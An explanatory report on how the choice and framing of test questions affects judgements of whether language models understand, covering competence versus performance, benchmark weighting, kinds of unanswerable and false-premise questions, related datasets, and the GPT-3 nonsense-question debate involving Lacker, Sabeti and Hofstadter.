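# How the choice of questions shapes judgements of what language models understand

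## What an answer can show about a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Most people judge such a program by asking it questions, and their judgement depends a good deal on which questions they ask. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes leading systems that pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine but fail at some basic tasks. The experts call such abilities "jagged". A critic who tested only those basic tasks and an examiner who marked only the medical exam would both have real evidence for opposite opinions of the same program.

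### From continuing text to answering questions

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text. The program guesses the next token (a word or a fragment of a word), and when the guess is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the right token more probable. After training, a user supplies some text, the *prompt*, and the program extends it. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called "temperature" controls how it picks. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the most probable token; at higher temperatures it draws at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers.

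Nothing in this procedure requires the program to answer a question. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had only this kind of training. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. The output may move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because the program continues the request as if it were text on a random web page. A page containing that line might well be a list of things to explain to children.

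Instruction tuning changed this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's method. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on roughly 13,000 prompts with such examples. The contractors also ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second model to predict which output a person would prefer. They then used its predictions as a reward, adjusting the language model to produce outputs that scored higher. The resulting model, InstructGPT, answered the Moon request in one sentence about people who went there and took pictures. Contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

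OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes instruction tuning as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. It argues that the tuning could add little because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. This argument is suggestive at best, since a small amount of training can still teach a model something. But *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) also supports OpenAI's view. It reports that instruction tuning improved how models did on language tasks but left almost unchanged a measure of linguistic knowledge that the researchers took from the models' internal activity. If this reading is right, GPT-3 without the tuning often failed at things it was in some sense able to do.

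### Competence and performance

Linguists had terms for this gap decades earlier. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the use of the language in actual situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker with no memory limits, distractions or slips of the tongue. Most people lose track of a sentence that begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", even though it follows the rules of English. Chomsky attributed this difficulty to limits on memory and similar factors rather than to the grammar.

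Psychologists also distinguish performance from competence in creatures that cannot explain themselves. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea what gravity will do. But when experimenters put on puppet shows in which some objects float unsupported, babies stare longer at the floating ones. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Other failures do reflect a lack of knowledge, as when an English speaker cannot follow a conversation in Mandarin.

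Saying that a program "knows" something may seem to presuppose that it has a mind. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) avoids this problem by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard in a given test. In this report, competence means what a system can do or know, and performance means what it outputs under given conditions.

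Researchers disagree about whether the distinction between competence and performance is useful for AI models, but one proposal makes it measurable. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) locates competence in the probabilities that a model assigns to strings of text, and performance in what it writes when prompted. A tester can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and have it reply 1 or 2. The tester can also check directly which sentence the model treats as more probable. Millière and Rathkopf report an experiment in which the direct check often gave better results. Judging sentences when asked is an additional skill, and a model can lack it even if it uses verbs correctly. The proposal works well for grammar but is harder to apply to something like a long proof,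 where there is no single pair of strings to compare.

### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

If a model solves a problem that appears nowhere in its training text, with no hint in the prompt, something in the program produced that solution. Luck is a poor explanation when thousands of wrong answers were possible. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a blog post about GPT-3's straight answers to absurd questions, concludes that a tester can prove that the model knows how to do something but cannot prove that it doesn't, since a slightly different prompt may do much better. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly holds that a failure supports the conclusion that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it.

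A model's wrong answer often has possible explanations other than a lack of understanding. For example, the prompt may leave out what the model needs. In one comparison, people did better than models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. Millière and Rathkopf recount that when a second researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

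The sampling method can also make an answer misleading. A commenter in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that at temperature 0, a model whose most probable continuation is wrong will give the same wrong answer every time, even if drawing several answers and ranking them would nearly always find the right one. Repeating the test at temperature 0 therefore adds no information.

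The format of the input and of the reply also affects what an answer can show. A model may receive "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters that a tester asks it to count. *Deflating Deflationism* compares this to a limit of perception. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a model that cannot reply in the form a psychological test requires, although the probabilities it assigns to the possible replies may show the competence being tested.

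A model's answer can also depend on how much computation the tester allows. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing more or fewer times before answering. Millière and Rathkopf show it completing a sentence about someone who made lamps from glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few passes the model favoured "jars", but after more passes, with the same weights, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Today's reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, use a similar effect, and a short limit on those steps can make them fail questions they would otherwise get right.

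*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that on certain tasks, how testers drew out a model's abilities mattered much more than which version of the model they tested. On this view, a claim about what a model can do that leaves out the testing conditions describes only how the model performed in one set-up.

Failures are still evidence, though they can be much weaker evidence than successes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model with a certain ability answers a fresh, open-ended question correctly 70% of the time and fails on the rest because of bad prompts, sampling or format. A model without the ability answers correctly by luck 1% of the time. A correct answer is then 70 times as likely from the able model as from the other. The model without the ability answers wrongly 99% of the time and the able one 30% of the time,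 so a wrong answer is only 3.3 times as likely from the model without it. Since these ratios multiply across independent tests, it would take four failures to outweigh one success.

The advantage nearly disappears if the question is not new. Suppose the question and its answer appeared so often in the training text that a model without the ability would get it right 60% of the time from memory. A correct answer would then favour ability by only 70 to 60, which is weak evidence. Millière and Rathkopf give the extreme case of a model that does sums by looking them up in a giant memorised table. It would get every sum in the table right but be incompetent at addition, because it could not do any others.

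A model that has not memorised an answer may still reach it by a shortcut, which also weakens the answer as evidence of understanding. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an imaginary traveller, Maha, who finds her way by a rule about turning right. The rule works until someone blocks one of the turns or she tries it in another city. A correct answer therefore counts fully as evidence only when the question is new to the model, hard to guess, and not answerable by a crude rule that might have worked on familiar questions. Testers often cannot check whether a question is new, because developers seldom publish their training data.

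Failures are stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when testers have ruled out other explanations. With the numbers above, three failures under three quite different prompts favour a missing ability by about 36 to 1, provided that no common fault caused all three. Firestone gives a real example. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, possibly because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since his vocal tract could not explain this, his failure was fairly good evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. People who test language models can also rule out other explanations, though this takes longer than reporting a single failure.

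### What a score adds up

Single answers rarely decide anything, so researchers collect questions into a *benchmark*, a fixed set with an answer key. MMLU, a widely used one, covers 57 subjects from mathematics to law. The score is usually the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write it in a more general form, which in simplified notation is:

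score = Σ p(x) · t(x)

The sum runs over all questions x, where t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it does not, and p(x) is the weight of x. The weights add up to 1, so on a benchmark of 1,000 equally weighted questions, every p(x) is 0.001.

The prompts, sampling and format discussed in the previous pages affect t(x); a different prompt can change it from 0 to 1. The choice of questions affects p(x), and it can change which of two models scores higher even when the models stay the same. Suppose model A answers 95% of ordinary questions and 40% of unusual ones correctly, while model B answers 85% and 70%. If u is the share of unusual questions in the set, A scores 0.95(1 − u) + 0.40u and B scores 0.85(1 − u) + 0.70u.

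| Share of unusual questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.5% | 83.5% |
| 25% | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 77.5% |

A leads by 6 points when 10% of the questions are unusual, and B leads by 10 points when 50% are. They tie at 25%, because A's 10-point lead on the other three quarters of the questions cancels B's 30-point lead on the unusual quarter.

Such a reversal can happen only if each model does better on some questions. Vafa and colleagues note that if A correctly answered every question that B did, and some others, no fixed set of weights could put B ahead. Otherwise the ranking depends on the mix of questions, and the right mix depends on what the score is for. A firm that wants a model for routine letters has little reason to care about the unusual half of the table, but someone asking whether a model has grasped a principle may care mostly about that half.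 Vafa and colleagues add that even relying on an ordinary benchmark score means assuming that real use will resemble the benchmark, and that users undermine this assumption when they choose questions according to what they believe a model can do.

### Four kinds of question

An *answerable* question has at least one correct direct answer. An *unanswerable* question has none, so the right response is to object, ask for more information, or say the answer is not known. An *adversarially selected* question is one that somebody wrote or kept because some model answers it wrongly. An *out-of-distribution* question is of a kind that is rare or absent in the text a model was trained on.

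Whether a question is answerable depends on the question itself, whether it is adversarially selected depends on how it was chosen, and whether it is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training text. More than one of these labels can therefore apply to the same question. For example, a puzzle might give a shuffled alphabet, x, q, b, m, t, k, and then ask: if "x q b" changes to "x q m", what does "q b m" change to? The last letter moves one place along, so the answer is "q b t". The question is answerable, and it is also out-of-distribution for a model whose training text almost always had the alphabet in its usual order. If the line giving the shuffled order is deleted, a reader can still work out that m follows b, but not what follows m, so the puzzle becomes unanswerable while remaining just as unfamiliar. If a tester tries both versions on a model and keeps whichever ones it gets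 wrong, those are also adversarially selected.

A wrong answer to a puzzle with a permuted alphabet would mean different things depending on whether the puzzle gives the alphabet's order. Researchers have found that language models perform worse on puzzles with permuted alphabets. Millière and Rathkopf describe the resulting dispute over whether the cause is weak reasoning by analogy or trouble counting positions in the list. Neither explanation fits a model that confidently gives a letter when the order is missing, because skill at analogies or counting could not have produced a correct one.

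## The kinds of question that have no answer

The alphabet puzzle has no answer without the line giving the order, because the reader needs that line to solve it. Other questions lack an answer for other reasons, and a good reply depends on the reason. "I don't know" is a bad reply to "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" because it leaves the asker believing that he did. "Are we alone in the universe?" makes sense even though nobody knows the answer, so it would be wrong to reply "That makes no sense."

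| Kind | Definition | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | The parts of the question do not fit together | What did the rug eat for lunch? | Say that it makes no sense, and why |
| False premise | The question takes something untrue for granted | When did Zuckerberg start Google? | Correct the premise |
| Missing information | The question omits a fact that the answer depends on | A train travels at 80 km/h. How far does it go? | Ask for the fact, or say how the answer depends on it |
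| Unknown to everyone | Nobody has established the answer | Are we alone in the universe? | Say that nobody knows, and what the evidence suggests |
| Matter of taste | The answer depends on a person's preferences | Would you rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea? | Say that it depends, and help the asker choose |
| Changed since training | The correct answer is no longer the one in the training text | How old is Barack Obama? | Look it up, or give an answer with its date |
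| Unknown to this model | An answer exists, but the model does not have it | Which joke did editors remove from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008? | Say "I don't know", or look it up |

Strictly speaking, the questions in the last two rows have answers. Obama has a definite age at any moment, and somebody could search Wikipedia's editing history for the joke. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives Obama's age as an example of a question that language models tend to get wrong because they handle time badly. A model can avoid the error by giving his date of birth, and his age as well if the prompt includes today's date.

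In *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, Davis (2021) recommends different replies to different kinds of unanswerable question about a photograph of a picnic. If someone asks whether a woman in the picture has perfect pitch, the best reply is that it isn't possible to tell. If someone asks what colour the horse is, it is better to say that there is no horse. A reply that also clears up the asker's confusion is better still, such as "Those aren't boots, they're black sandals." If someone asks about the rug's lunch, Davis recommends replying "What are you talking about?"

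Philosophers call sentences like the one about the rug *category mistakes*. Magidor (2025), in *Category Mistakes*, gives the examples "The number two is blue" and "The theory of relativity is eating breakfast". They seem odd in a different way from a plain falsehood such as 2 + 2 = 5 or an ungrammatical string such as "The ran this". Her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why they are hard to define more strictly. Defining category mistakes as grammatical but meaningless sentences assumes that they are meaningless, which is controversial. Defining them as meaningful sentences that are neither true nor false does not distinguish them from vague sentences such as "John is tall", which many philosophers also consider neither true nor false.

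Some philosophers treat category mistakes as a kind of false premise, because "eating breakfast" presupposes that the subject is the sort of thing that eats. A rough way to tell them from ordinary false premises is to ask whether the premise could have been true. Zuckerberg might have started Google, but a real rug could not eat lunch. The difference matters to a grader mainly because an ordinary false premise usually has a true counterpart that a good reply can supply, such as that Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google.

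### False premises and the King of France

Philosophers have argued about false premises for more than a century, mostly over Bertrand Russell's sentence "The present king of France is bald". France has no king. As the encyclopedia article *Presupposition* explains, Russell considered the sentence false because it asserts that there is one. In symbols, his analysis is:

∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

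That is, someone is king of France, nobody else is, and he is bald. The first part is untrue, so the whole is false.

P. F. Strawson argued in 1950 that a speaker who says something about a king presupposes that the king exists without asserting it. If there is no king, the question of truth or falsity "simply doesn't arise", as *Presuppositions, negation, and existence* quotes Strawson. Malinowski gives Strawson's definition, on which a statement S presupposes S′ if and only if S′ must be true for S to be either true or false. Rumfitt (1998), in *Presupposition*, illustrates this with "Kepler died in misery", which presupposes that Kepler existed.

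Suppose a tester asks a model whether the present king of France is bald, and it replies "No". For Russell, "The king of France is not bald" has two readings. It is true if it means that it is not the case that France has exactly one king and he is bald, and false if it means that France has exactly one king and he is not bald. A grader who follows Russell could therefore accept "No", as long as the model does not go on to say that the king has hair. A grader who follows Strawson has to reject both "No" and "Yes" and give credit only for pointing out that France has no king.

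The two views agree about questions that ask for a number, a date or a name. Suppose someone asks how many hairs the king of France has. For Russell, "The king of France has n hairs" is false for every n, including 0, because it asserts that he exists. For Strawson, it isn't true for any n either. No direct answer is correct, so the grader should look for an objection to the question.

Yes-or-no questions cause trouble in real tests too. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, asked several language models "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?" One model, Bloom, replied that they are not and that tigers' eggs are smaller. On Russell's view the "no" would have been defensible by itself, but the rest of the reply shows that Bloom was not denying that tigers lay eggs. A tester who records only "yes" or "no" cannot tell whether a "no" denies the premise.

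*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) adopts S. J. Kaplan's 1978 standard that the adequate reply to such a question is to deny its premise. "No, tigers don't lay eggs" would satisfy Russell, Strawson and the person asking. Russell treated the dispute partly as a matter of convenience. In his 1957 reply to Strawson, quoted by Łukowski, Olszewski and colleagues, he found it "more convenient" to define "false" so that every significant sentence is either true or false. That definition may be enough for a logician, but a grader also needs to know whether the reply would leave the asker misinformed, as a bare "No" to the question of whether the king is bald probably would.

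A rule against every bare "no" would still be too strict. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* reports Strawson's observation that "The king of France is behind that door" seems false. It largely accepts von Fintel's explanation that people reject such a sentence because it contains another untruth besides the missing king. Anyone can open the door and see that no king is there, whatever they believe about France. PhilPapers' *presuppositional account of descriptions* makes a similar point about "The King of France is sitting in that chair" and calls such judgements highly sensitive to context.

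### Questions that only look unanswerable

"How many kidneys does a pencil have?" has a true answer, "none", though it sounds like nonsense. The pencil exists, unlike the king of France, and people often answer "none" when asked how many children they have. Hu and colleagues nevertheless count the similar question "How many eyes does the sun have?" as having a false premise. They break a question down into the claims it assumes, here ⟨sun, has property, eye⟩, and call the premise false if any such claim is untrue. On their definition, "Does the sun have eyes?" is an ordinary question, because it asks about that claim instead of assuming it. When the question is how many eyes the sun has, a fair grader would accept either "none" or an objection to the question, and reject "The sun has one eye", which one model answered. "What colour are a pencil's kidneys?" is harder to answer than either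 "how many" question.

The question "Can ten elephants fit in one Tesla?" is strange, but elephants and cars both have sizes, so it has an answer, which is no. A response from a model that called the question meaningless would be wrong, even though it might look suitably sceptical.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, one of several questions meant to expose its lack of understanding. In an online discussion of their examples, a commenter said that an asylum seeker had walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours. The post under discussion says he only "nearly" made it, and whether that counts as a record is debatable, but the question is not absurd. Another commenter thought that a reply saying humans cannot walk on water would be factually wrong but would still show some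 understanding of the world. A grader who cares about truth could mark that reply differently from one who cares about understanding.

Test-makers can also overlook exceptions like the tunnel. Hu and colleagues list "How far can a fish walk on the street?" as a question about something fish cannot do, but walking catfish cross wet roads. Whether a question has an answer can also depend on what counts as one. Davis mentions the integral of sin(sin(x)), which exists but cannot be written as a formula using the standard functions of school mathematics. A student asked for such a formula should say that there is none, but an engineer who needs a number can still compute one.

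### A flaw in the question or a gap in the model

Davis recalls an example that he attributes to John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. One person asks another whether the President is sitting or standing at this moment. The other has no idea, and the first says, "Think harder." The question has an answer, which anyone in the room with the President knows, but the person being asked can tell that no amount of thought will supply it.

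Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, distinguish *data uncertainty*, where a question has no unique objective answer because it is ambiguous or incomplete, from *model uncertainty*, where it has a unique answer that the model cannot reach without outside help. The distinction matters because a model should ask the user to clarify a vague question, but asking the user won't help if the model needs a search engine.

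The test set UA-Bench contains more than 3,500 questions from six existing datasets. For each question, a model must either give an answer or output a label of "data uncertainty" or "model uncertainty". The researchers decided in advance which questions had no answer, as earlier test-makers did for sets such as AbstentionBench (2025). But they did not decide in advance which questions were cases of model uncertainty. An answerable question counts as one for any model that fails it. The right response to a question can therefore differ between models, and it can change when developers release a better model.

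Ren and colleagues scored 18 models from 0 to 100 on each label, combining how many cases a model found with how reliable its label was. On questions of knowledge, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 for data uncertainty but 4.0 for model uncertainty. Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, scored 72.0 and 29.0. These figures suggest that models recognise flawed questions more easily than their own ignorance. They are less useful for ranking models, because each model's score for model uncertainty depends on a different set of failures. Gemini 3 Flash solved 89.8% of the answerable mathematics problems, so its model uncertainty score in mathematics depends on the remaining tenth.

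Models confused the labels in both directions. Some called the question about the "Dragon" joke vague when it was only obscure. Others attributed their failure on this problem to their own lack of ability: Marissa makes ¾ as many pounds of chocolates in one hour as Ruiz makes in two, so how many pounds do they make together in 12 hours? If Ruiz makes r pounds in two hours, he makes 6r in 12 hours and Marissa makes 9r, for a total of 15r. The problem never gives r, so the right label is data uncertainty, regardless of the model's skill at algebra. A helpful reply would answer 15r and ask for r.

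The boundary is less clear elsewhere. Ren and colleagues say that "What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?" has no objective answer, and they marked a model wrong for replying that it lacked the relevant studies. But researchers could interview deaf people, and a summary of what they reported would at least partly answer the question. Model uncertainty also covers quite different gaps. One test problem is to find the number of ways to place 2,500 kings on a 100 × 100 chessboard under certain conditions, and the answer is 2. Thinking harder might help with that problem, but not with the deleted joke. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may be too weak to notice that a hard problem is badly posed.

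### Where test-makers got their questions

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which extends an earlier test in which every answer was a string of words in an accompanying paragraph. Systems could do well on the earlier test by picking the words that best matched the question. The researchers therefore paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraphs did not answer, but for which they contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act and a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, but does not name the treaty. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which made the Bald Eagle Protection Act the tempting wrong answer. About half of the wrong answers to such questions, from both computer systems and people, exactly matched the tempting one.

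In SQuAD 2.0, "unanswerable" means only that the paragraph does not contain the answer. Another of its questions is "Who discovered *Y. pestis*?" Most encyclopedias credit Alexandre Yersin with discovering this bacterium, which causes plague, so a chatbot that gives his name without having the paragraph is right. Rajpurkar and colleagues also checked 100 of the questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7% had an answer in the paragraph. The dataset is still in use. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study why models answer when they should abstain.

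To collect false premises that people had written by accident, Yu and colleagues took the questions for CREPE from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators read each question with its most upvoted reply and recorded whether the reply corrected a false premise. Of the 8,466 questions, 26% had a false premise. A typical example is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", which wrongly assumes that power plants store current. An earlier study of the same forum found only 10%, because it did not count replies that rejected part of a premise.

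The premises of real questions are hard to identify because people often leave them unstated. Someone on the forum asked how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies. The most popular reply explained that boards meet only occasionally, but annotators could not agree on whether the asker had assumed that boards run a company day to day. Yu and colleagues had people look for false premises without seeing the most popular reply, then analysed 44 errors. Nearly half came from disagreements about what the question meant, whether it made the assumption, or whether the assumption was worth correcting.

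SelfAware also contains questions from real users, but of a different kind. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected 2,858 from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts independently judged unanswerable. In a sample of 100, they found 27 matters of taste, 25 unsettled scientific questions, 23 philosophical questions, 15 about the future and 10 with "too many variables". In one of the last group, John has earned 24 dollars in all, and the question is how long the money would last if he spent 3 or 5 dollars a week. This arguably has an answer, which is eight weeks at 3 dollars a week or nearly five weeks at 5 dollars. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* raises a broader objection, that sorting such questions requires reading comprehension and not knowledge of one's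 own limits. For example, a reader can recognise that a question is a matter of taste without knowing the limits of their own knowledge.

For FalseQA, Hu and colleagues had 20 annotators write questions with obvious false premises. The researchers first drafted 29 examples and sorted them into eight types of error, such as events that never happened and logical conflicts ("How to sit down while walking?"). The annotators then wrote their own questions and changed each as little as possible to make a matching sound question. For example, they changed "List a software that is developed by Edison" by replacing Edison with Bill Gates. The two questions in each of the resulting 2,365 pairs have nearly the same wording, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognising the style of trick questions.

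Hu and colleagues say that false-premise questions rarely appear in ordinary text, while Yu and colleagues found that a quarter of the questions on a forum had false premises. Both claims can be true if they concern different kinds of premise. Hu and colleagues wanted premises that any adult would reject at once, and they avoided naturally occurring false premises partly because people find them hard to spot. The forum users who asked false-premise questions did not know that their premises were false.

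Accidents also produce unanswerable questions that test authors would be unlikely to write. Davis describes VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and asked about through an app. People could not answer 28% of the questions. Many of the photographs were very poor, and many recordings started too late to catch the first word or two. A model might reject every false premise in FalseQA and still describe an object in a blurred photograph, or explain in detail how power plants store current.

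## The argument from nonsense answers to lack of understanding

Before CREPE, FalseQA and SelfAware, people based their arguments about unanswerable questions on a few dozen that had been typed into GPT-3 by hand. The argument began in July 2020, when the software engineer Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. In a Turing test, a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Lacker wanted to know how close the new model came to passing. Because GPT-3 only continues text, he began his sessions with a prompt suggested by OpenAI. It contained five factual questions with correct answers, including one that said Eisenhower was president of the United States in 1955.

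GPT-3 answered Lacker's first questions well. It answered that a giraffe has two eyes, and that a dog might be in a bad mood because it was hungry or hot. Lacker then looked for facts too dull for any web page to mention, and asked which of two objects was heavier. GPT-3 got four of five comparisons right, but answered that a pencil was heavier than a toaster. So he moved on to questions that nobody would ask. GPT-3 answered that his foot had two eyes. When he asked "How many rainbows does it take to jump from Hawaii to seventeen?", it answered two. It also answered yes when he asked whether it understood these questions.

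Lacker concluded that anyone judging a Turing test should include some nonsense questions. He also warned that GPT-3's behaviour could change drastically with the prompt, and noted that his prompt contained no examples of nonsense questions.

### A prompt that allows an objection

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied on Twitter with a different prompt. It introduced a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, with two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then answered "yo be real" when asked how many bonks are in a quoit, although its answer to Lacker's prompt had been three. Cammarata's explanation was that GPT-3 continues the text with whatever the AI in that text would probably say, whether or not that is right. The answerer in Lacker's prompt had never objected to anything.

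Cammarata had tried only a few prompts and might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti ran a larger trial, which he reported in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. He wrote a prompt containing about a dozen worked examples, some sensible and some nonsense, and set the temperature to 0. He added each new question to the end of the prompt and removed it before asking the next, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

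| Type of question | Example | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | What's the address for San Francisco City Hall? | 8 of 10 |
| About something physically impossible | Can a bulldozer fit inside a breadbox? | 6 of 6 |
| Unknowable | What's Larry Page's Gmail password? | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | How much does red weigh? | 14 of 15 |
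| Sensible versions of nonsense test questions | How many kidneys does a cow have? | 5 of 5 |
| Sensible versions of nonsense examples in the prompt | Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows? | 2 of 8 |

In Sabeti's summary, 14 of 15 nonsense questions were rejected and 29 of the 36 sensible questions in the first four rows were accepted. Including the rewritten questions in the last two rows lowers the acceptance rate for sensible questions from 81% to 73% (36 of 49).

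"Sorted correctly" refers only to whether GPT-3 said "yo be real". It accepted all six questions about physical impossibilities but got four of them wrong, saying, for instance, that a bulldozer fits inside a breadbox. The score for unknowable questions is also hard to interpret, because the prompt offered no way to say "I don't know". "Yo be real" was arguably the best available reply to the question about Page's password, but Sabeti counted it as an error, while GPT-3 got credit for predicting that the New York Yankees will win baseball's World Series in 2055.

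The rewritten questions are the most informative part of the trial. GPT-3 accepted "How many kidneys does a cow have?" after rejecting the same question about a pencil. But it rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?" after the prompt listed "Where do rocks learn to play piano?" as nonsense. It also rejected three questions about rainbows in Hawaii, apparently because the prompt's examples included the question about jumping from Hawaii to seventeen.

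Even the first word of a question could matter. GPT-3 rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense, and Sabeti noticed that both examples in his prompt that began with "How" were nonsense questions. He added two sensible ones, about changing a tyre and how a radio works. GPT-3 then answered correctly, and "yo" was no longer among its ten most probable first words. Sabeti counted the question as a success, which is generous, because he had changed the prompt after seeing the error. Still, the fix suggests that the mistake came from the examples rather than from a lack of knowledge about hard drives.

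GPT-3's objections were also less certain than the replies alone suggest. With Cammarata's prompt, the probability that its reply to the question about bonks would start with "yo", the first word of the objection, was 36%, and the probability that it would start like a straight answer was 17.5%. GPT-3 would therefore produce the objection every time at temperature 0, but would sometimes produce a made-up number at a higher temperature.

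### Hofstadter's argument, premise by premise

*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in The Economist in June 2022, includes nine exchanges that Hofstadter and Bender had with GPT-3. They asked, "When was Egypt transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge?", and GPT-3 answered October 13, 2017. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. When they asked why the number of Barack Obama's friends is not prime, it answered that Obama himself isn't a prime number. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

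He was mainly arguing against people who thought that such systems were close to consciousness. But his case against understanding can stand by itself, and it goes roughly like this:

1. GPT-3 answers absurd questions fluently and directly.
2. A system that had the concepts in those questions would notice that they are absurd.
3. People are impressed by GPT-3 because they ask easy questions, whose answers are already in publicly available text.
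4. So there are no concepts behind GPT-3's answers, only an enormous amount of absorbed text.

Nobody disputes that GPT-3 gave the answers Hofstadter printed, but he did not publish the prompt or the settings, or say how many other questions he and Bender had tried. If they asked all nine of the printed questions in one session, each invented answer became part of the text that GPT-3 was continuing, which made another invented answer more likely.

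The nine questions are also less alike than Hofstadter's argument suggests. The question about the Golden Gate Bridge crossing Egypt has a false premise but is not nonsense, because a bridge could be carried across Egypt in pieces, much as London Bridge was moved to Arizona around 1970. Egypt could not cross a bridge. Another question was how many parts a violin will break into if someone drops a jelly bean on it. The violin won't break, and GPT-3 could have said so without challenging the question, but it answered four. This may be the most damaging of the nine answers, because it can't be excused by a prompt that left no room for objections.

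The premise that a system with concepts would notice the absurdity is harder to assess, because people could observe only whether GPT-3 mentioned it. If a novelist has a know-all character explain what eggs eat for breakfast, readers do not conclude that the novelist is ignorant about eggs. If Cammarata was right, GPT-3 was in a similar position, since it was writing lines for a character who answers every question.

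One reader of a LessWrong post about Hofstadter's questions was not convinced by this kind of excuse, arguing that people often write "I don't know" on the internet, so a program that imitates internet text should sometimes object. The reply has some force, but GPT-3 was estimating what would come next after a particular prompt, not how often people object in general, and in Lacker's prompt five questions in a row got straight answers.

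Hofstadter's claim that GPT-3 "just starts babbling randomly" when it has no relevant training text is more doubtful, because it answered "when" with a date and "how many" with a number. When Lacker asked who was president of the United States in 1700, GPT-3 said William Penn, the founder of Pennsylvania, and for 1600 it said Elizabeth I. Both answers are wrong, since the United States did not exist yet, but Lacker pointed out that the people GPT-3 named had all been in charge of something connected with America at around the right time. The answers show that GPT-3 had some information about who governed what and when, but not that it understood what a president is.

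The claim about easy questions matters to the argument because GPT-3 also gave many good answers. If it had found all of them in its training text, they would be no evidence that it had concepts. Lacker tried to get around this by asking questions about weight, but asked too few. Mice and elephants are a stock comparison, so the first question should not count. GPT-3 got three of the other four right, and someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well 31% of the time.

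Lacker also asked some sensible questions that support Hofstadter better than the nonsense questions do. In one, he described a box containing a marble and a paper clip, then added a pencil and removed the marble. GPT-3 answered that a paper clip was left, omitting the pencil. It omitted the pencil again when he put two shoes and a pencil in the box and took out one shoe. These questions are new, simple and answerable, so a tendency to answer nonsense without objecting cannot explain the failures. The prompt may still be partly responsible. Lacker linked to a demonstration by the writer Gwern Branwen of a prompt that enabled GPT-3 to handle a sequence of operations.

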